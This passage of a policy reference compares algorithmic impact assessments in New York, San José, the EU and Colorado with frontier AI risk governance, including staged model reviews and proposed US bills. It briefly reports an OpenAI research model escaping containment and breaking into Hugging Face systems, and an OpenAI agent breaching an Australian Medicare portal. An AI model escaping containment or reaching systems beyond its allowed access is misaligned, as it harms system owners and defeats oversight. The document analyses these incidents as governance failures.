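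Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed such investigations but that the department rarely conducted them. In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

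The department has since become more aggressive, though not obviously in enforcing this law. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026 after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) involve issues such as delivery workers' pay and illegal employment agency fees, and none falls under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the areas under scrutiny and advises companies to take stock of their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and such a study is closer to an impact assessment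 than the audits are.

New York supports the observation about relations between institutions most clearly. The law makes employers responsible for software that most of them lease from vendors, and lets them decide whether it applies to them. New York also supports the observation about remedies, since the law doesn't require anyone to change anything after a bad result. But public access helped the department find the 32 companies it reviewed. It used publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified employers with published audits. This seems to strengthen Metcalf and colleagues' case for letting outsiders read the documents, even though the outsiders had no power to act on what they read.

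### San José: asking the people affected

Data & Society has also tried out its own assessment method. In May 2023 it launched the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab to develop assessments led by the concerns of the people a system would affect. The Lab wrote the reports on its own work, but it was frank about where that work fell short.

Its pilot in San José, California, concerned object detection, software that recognises things in images. According to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), the city council had told staff in July 2023 to find out whether such software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district. Companies used the pictures to train their software to spot potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living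 in.

The city's digital privacy office expected objections and was already working with the Lab so that local organisations could respond before any wider use of the software. Many of the residents who took part worked for immigrant rights, and the city contacted groups representing homeless people. Residents feared that the city would use the software to punish people living in tents or vehicles, who needed housing and support. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about the high rents that had pushed people into their vehicles.

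Meanwhile, *The Guardian* ran a front-page article about the pilot that raised many of the same concerns, and the public reaction was fierce. The city shifted its aim from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety only after that. By December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a project to find hazards such as potholes, which it detected with 97% accuracy. This change of aim is easier to reverse than a ban would be, since the same cameras can also film tents.

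One case can't show that the city would have ignored its residents without the article. It had set up the consultation to inform a decision it had not yet made. Still, the order of events fits the observation that participation is not accountability. The residents had given their views through the official process, and the city changed course after embarrassing press coverage.

The assessment had some influence on what the city chose instead, because road safety had emerged as a priority in the sessions with residents. This is the best evidence in the three cases for Watkins and colleagues' hopeful observation that an assessment makes room for alternatives. The pilot also suggests that they may have been too pessimistic about early assessment. Residents with no special training pointed to a serious possible harm before the city had adopted the system, although nobody can check their prediction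 if the city never uses the system that way.

Young and Kneese argue that assessors should report directly to senior decision-makers, and should treat the delay an assessment causes as useful in itself, because it gives staff time to absorb what residents tell them. They also recommend working in public where possible, while keeping some sessions private for the people most at risk. City staff told them that an earlier, public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. Young and Kneese also suggest alliances with journalists and advocacy groups, but acknowledge that assessors often need a close partnership with an organisation to see its system at all, and that an organisation has less reason to give access to people who may brief the press.

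The Lab's other two early pilots dealt with support for victims of gender-based violence in South Africa and with a wellness company in San Francisco. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which summarises all three pilots, reports that participants again raised risks that a technical audit would miss, such as retraumatising survivors or making people dependent on a wellness chatbot. They also questioned whether automation suited the problem at all. But the institute concludes that findings have influence only when backed by outside pressure, such as news media or a policy mandate, and that assessments otherwise risk "sliding into symbolism".

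In May 2026 Data & Society, working with the GovAI Coalition, turned the method into a guide for city staff, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*. Staff first decide which community organisations to approach. They then hold a 90-minute introduction to AI with each group, followed by a session that includes about an hour's discussion of the planned system. The guide contains scripts, consent forms and instructions to budget for interpreters, gift cards and, if possible, childcare. It recommends starting while the project is still an idea, but also has advice for agencies that start during a pilot, after deployment or during a public row.

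Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, the toolkit produces no score and, by its own description, "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system". This avoids the problems of choosing measurable stand-ins for harm, but leaves a council with no simple way to compare two projects or set a limit that a system must not exceed. The toolkit recommends that agencies publish their reports and share them with the people who took part, as the San José experience suggested they should, but an agency can still go ahead with a project if the feedback is unfavourable.

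## Rights assessments in Europe, state law in the US, and risk assessments of frontier AI

City agencies that use Data & Society's toolkit do so voluntarily. The European Union has made a rights assessment compulsory for public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI, but the requirement has not yet taken effect.

### Europe's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires certain organisations to assess how an AI system may affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, credits the European Parliament with adding the assessment to the law. The European Commission's draft stressed fundamental rights but did little to protect them. The Act is mainly a product safety law, but the assessment comes from the tradition of corporate human rights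 assessments and data protection assessments.

The duty falls on the organisation that uses a system, and only if the use is on the Act's high-risk list. Public bodies must do the assessment, as must private companies that provide public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. The duty does not cover most private employers, even though hiring software is on the high-risk list. A supermarket that screens applicants with such software owes no Article 27 assessment, though New York's Local Law 144 might require it to publish a bias audit.

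Organisations must do the assessment before they first use the system. Suppose a city wants software to help decide which benefit claims to refuse. Officials would describe where the software fits into their process, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms those groups risk. They would also explain how staff will supervise it and what the city will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They could reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one by the software's maker. If the facts changed, they would have to update their own assessment.

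The city must then send its results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office. It doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead, but the authority can order changes to a high-risk system that endangers fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. This power makes the authority a forum in Watkins and colleagues' sense. The authority will need staff who can recognise a poor assessment. New York's consumer protection department said it lacked comparable expertise.

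Affected people have a weaker position. In 2023 Parliament proposed that organisations involve representatives of affected groups and give them six weeks to respond. The final Act moved this to a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty, stating that organisations "could" involve such groups. Public authorities must put a summary of their findings in an EU database, but not for systems used in policing, migration or border control, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of their liberty. Banks and insurers don't have to publish anything. People can complain to the authority, but someone refused a loan may never see the assessment that could support their complaint.

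Mantelero calls the lack of a method for assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room", because few people have experience of applying human rights assessment to AI. He also says the Act allows some harmful side effects in return for the later benefits of innovation. The worry in "Six Observations" about cost-benefit reasoning is therefore relevant, since Article 27 sets no level of harm at which an organisation must abandon a system.

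Nobody can yet check how the assessment works in practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first date applies to Article 27, since the second is for AI in regulated products such as machinery, which the article does not cover.

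### Colorado, and a duty to act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required many companies to assess AI systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and to repeat the assessment every year and after substantial changes. The state's attorney general could have demanded to see the results, but the public could not. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before any company had to do an assessment, it replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which drops the impact assessments and relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review, starting in January 2027.

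Unlike most assessment regimes, the abandoned law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems, so a company that found a problem and ignored it could have broken the law. But a company that followed the prescribed procedures, including the assessment, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. This resembles the process that Selbst fears, in which paperwork becomes evidence of fairness.

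In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) looked to tools that private industry could adopt, because US legislators seemed reluctant to regulate at the time. She proposed codes of conduct and a "human impact statement" for AI, modelled on earlier impact statements. On its own, such a statement has the same weakness as BSR's report on Myanmar, because the company decides whether to act on it.

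A substantive duty would remove that choice by requiring the company to fix the harms it found or give up the system, which is more than US environmental law requires of federal agencies. Legislators would have to decide how much harm is too much, a question that Watkins and colleagues leave open. Companies would also have a reason to look less carefully for harms, because honest findings would cost them more. Independent assessors could help, as could protecting whistleblowers, another of Katyal's proposals, since employees may know what a statement left out.

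### Frontier AI: which harms count

AI companies also assess their most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, for catastrophic risks. Watkins and colleagues wrote about decisions that affect individuals and did not consider such models, so applying their questions to frontier AI is this reference's own idea.

OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a risk counts as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

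This threshold excludes most of the harms that "Six Observations" is about. In the earlier example of benefits software, 200 claimants who were wrongly cut off lost a total of $4 million. At that rate, 50,000 claimants would lose $1 billion, but their losses still wouldn't be property damage from one incident. The threshold is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but a company can comply with that law without learning much about the people its models affect every day.

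### When companies assess their models

The division between assessments before and after deployment works for a credit score, which harms nobody until a lender uses it, but a frontier model can cause harm before it is deployed. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company did not plan to release got past its containment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

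OpenAI now reviews models in stages, which its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists as research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model behaving as intended. Before public release, the company runs more tests, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

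OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

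Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. He also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

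Amodei would put into law the kind of delay that Young and Kneese valued in San José, though it may not gain much time. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause in AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

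These proposals for a longer series of reviews fit the paper's argument about timing better than a single check before launch would. They still leave open what a company should do when early tests are ambiguous.

### Who can demand changes

OpenAI can stop training a model or withhold it if the evidence for its safety is insufficient. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal safety advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This gives the assessment more force than a report that management can ignore. But by Watkins and colleagues' standard, OpenAI is still both actor and forum, as Facebook was in Myanmar.

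Governments have begun to depend on such self-assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 criteria to examine the frameworks of the twelve AI companies that had published them. It observes that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as accountability mechanisms and include them in reporting requirements. This is close to the drift towards self-regulation that Watkins and colleagues feared, because a law that holds a company to its own framework lets the company help decide what it must do.

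Under Amodei's plan, government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company. The government could block releases, internal deployments and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these powers but doubts that Amodei's "well-defined administrative process" could avoid contested judgements, given how undeveloped the science of risk assessment is.

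A regulator's power to test AI models is much weaker if it cannot also block their release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, critiques a proposed framework under which a US government centre would test every frontier model before release. The centre could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed centre that missed its deadlines would therefore let models through by default.

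Three proposals before the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
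| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Companies have tried to influence these rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. He argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Six weeks later Amodei endorsed a government power to block models. Either the draft or the endorsement could be evidence of the company's intentions, but a regulator should not have to depend on those intentions.

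So far the proposals have not simply moved towards what companies might prefer. In July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. Their prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, but the White House may not welcome them, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

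The White House has also acted without waiting for Congress, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The developers will choose and presumably pay the auditors, an arrangement that has raised doubts about independence in other assessment regimes.

### The Medicare breach

Without a forum, people outside a company can learn of an incident months late, as happened in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

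The delay mattered regardless of how much damage the breach did. For about three months, the government did not know about the breach, so it could not investigate it, check whether the portal was still vulnerable, warn anyone whose information the agent might have reached, or demand changes.

OpenAI's disclosure policy, as the Japanese report describes it, leaves most of this to the company. OpenAI investigates a failed safeguard whether or not anyone was harmed, and tells outsiders about it when possible and appropriate. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the internal safety group settles any disagreements. This policy may reveal more incidents than one that counts only proven harm, but the organisation whose system an agent entered has no vote on publication.

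Amodei would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. A breach with minor direct effects might not count as serious, and it would fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A duty to promptly notify the owner of an affected system would suit such cases better, because it would not depend on how much damage the company thought it had done.

The publicly reported response consisted of political criticism and plans for tougher rules, which may prevent later incidents but do not compensate anyone for this one. The SAFE AI Act's liability provision is aimed at this general kind of harm, though whether a foreign government could use it would depend on the final text. Amodei writes that following AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That would avoid the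 presumption in Colorado's abandoned law, but people still need to know about an incident before they can sue over it.

### Where the comparison fits badly

Frontier assessments often concern harms that nobody has yet experienced. A test can measure how well a model answers questions about making a pathogen, but there is no record of attacks to show how well the score predicts one. Data & Society's advice to keep impacts close to harms is hard to follow when the harm is hypothetical, and assessors who wait for better evidence might not get it until after a catastrophe.

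Participation also works differently for frontier AI. San José could invite people living near the cameras and groups that represent homeless residents. A model that might help someone start a pandemic threatens almost everyone, so there is no particular community to ask. The public can still have a say in how much risk a government should accept, but residents' local knowledge, which was so useful in San José, is little help in assessing whether a model can design a weapon.

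Publication is also harder for frontier AI. Besides Selbst's concern about candour, a detailed result could show an attacker which dangerous task a model can do or which safeguard fails. Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish a summary of their test results, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds regular public risk reports and a published review by an independent evaluator. This seems a sensible compromise if the evaluator can see the full results and say publicly that a summary is misleading, because otherwise readers have to trust the company's own account.

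Even a thorough assessment of a model may reveal little about how an organisation will use it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot built from several organisations' components. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The system retrieves their messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a formal report goes on the employee's file. Testing the language model alone would miss this problem, and there may be no single supplier who can see the whole chain or who knows who should fix it.

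Frontier assessments therefore cannot replace the kind that Watkins and colleagues studied. If a bank builds its credit scoring on a frontier model, the developer's tests for bioweapons and cyberattacks won't identify which borrowers the system treats unfairly. From December 2027, Article 27 will require the bank to look for those harms itself.
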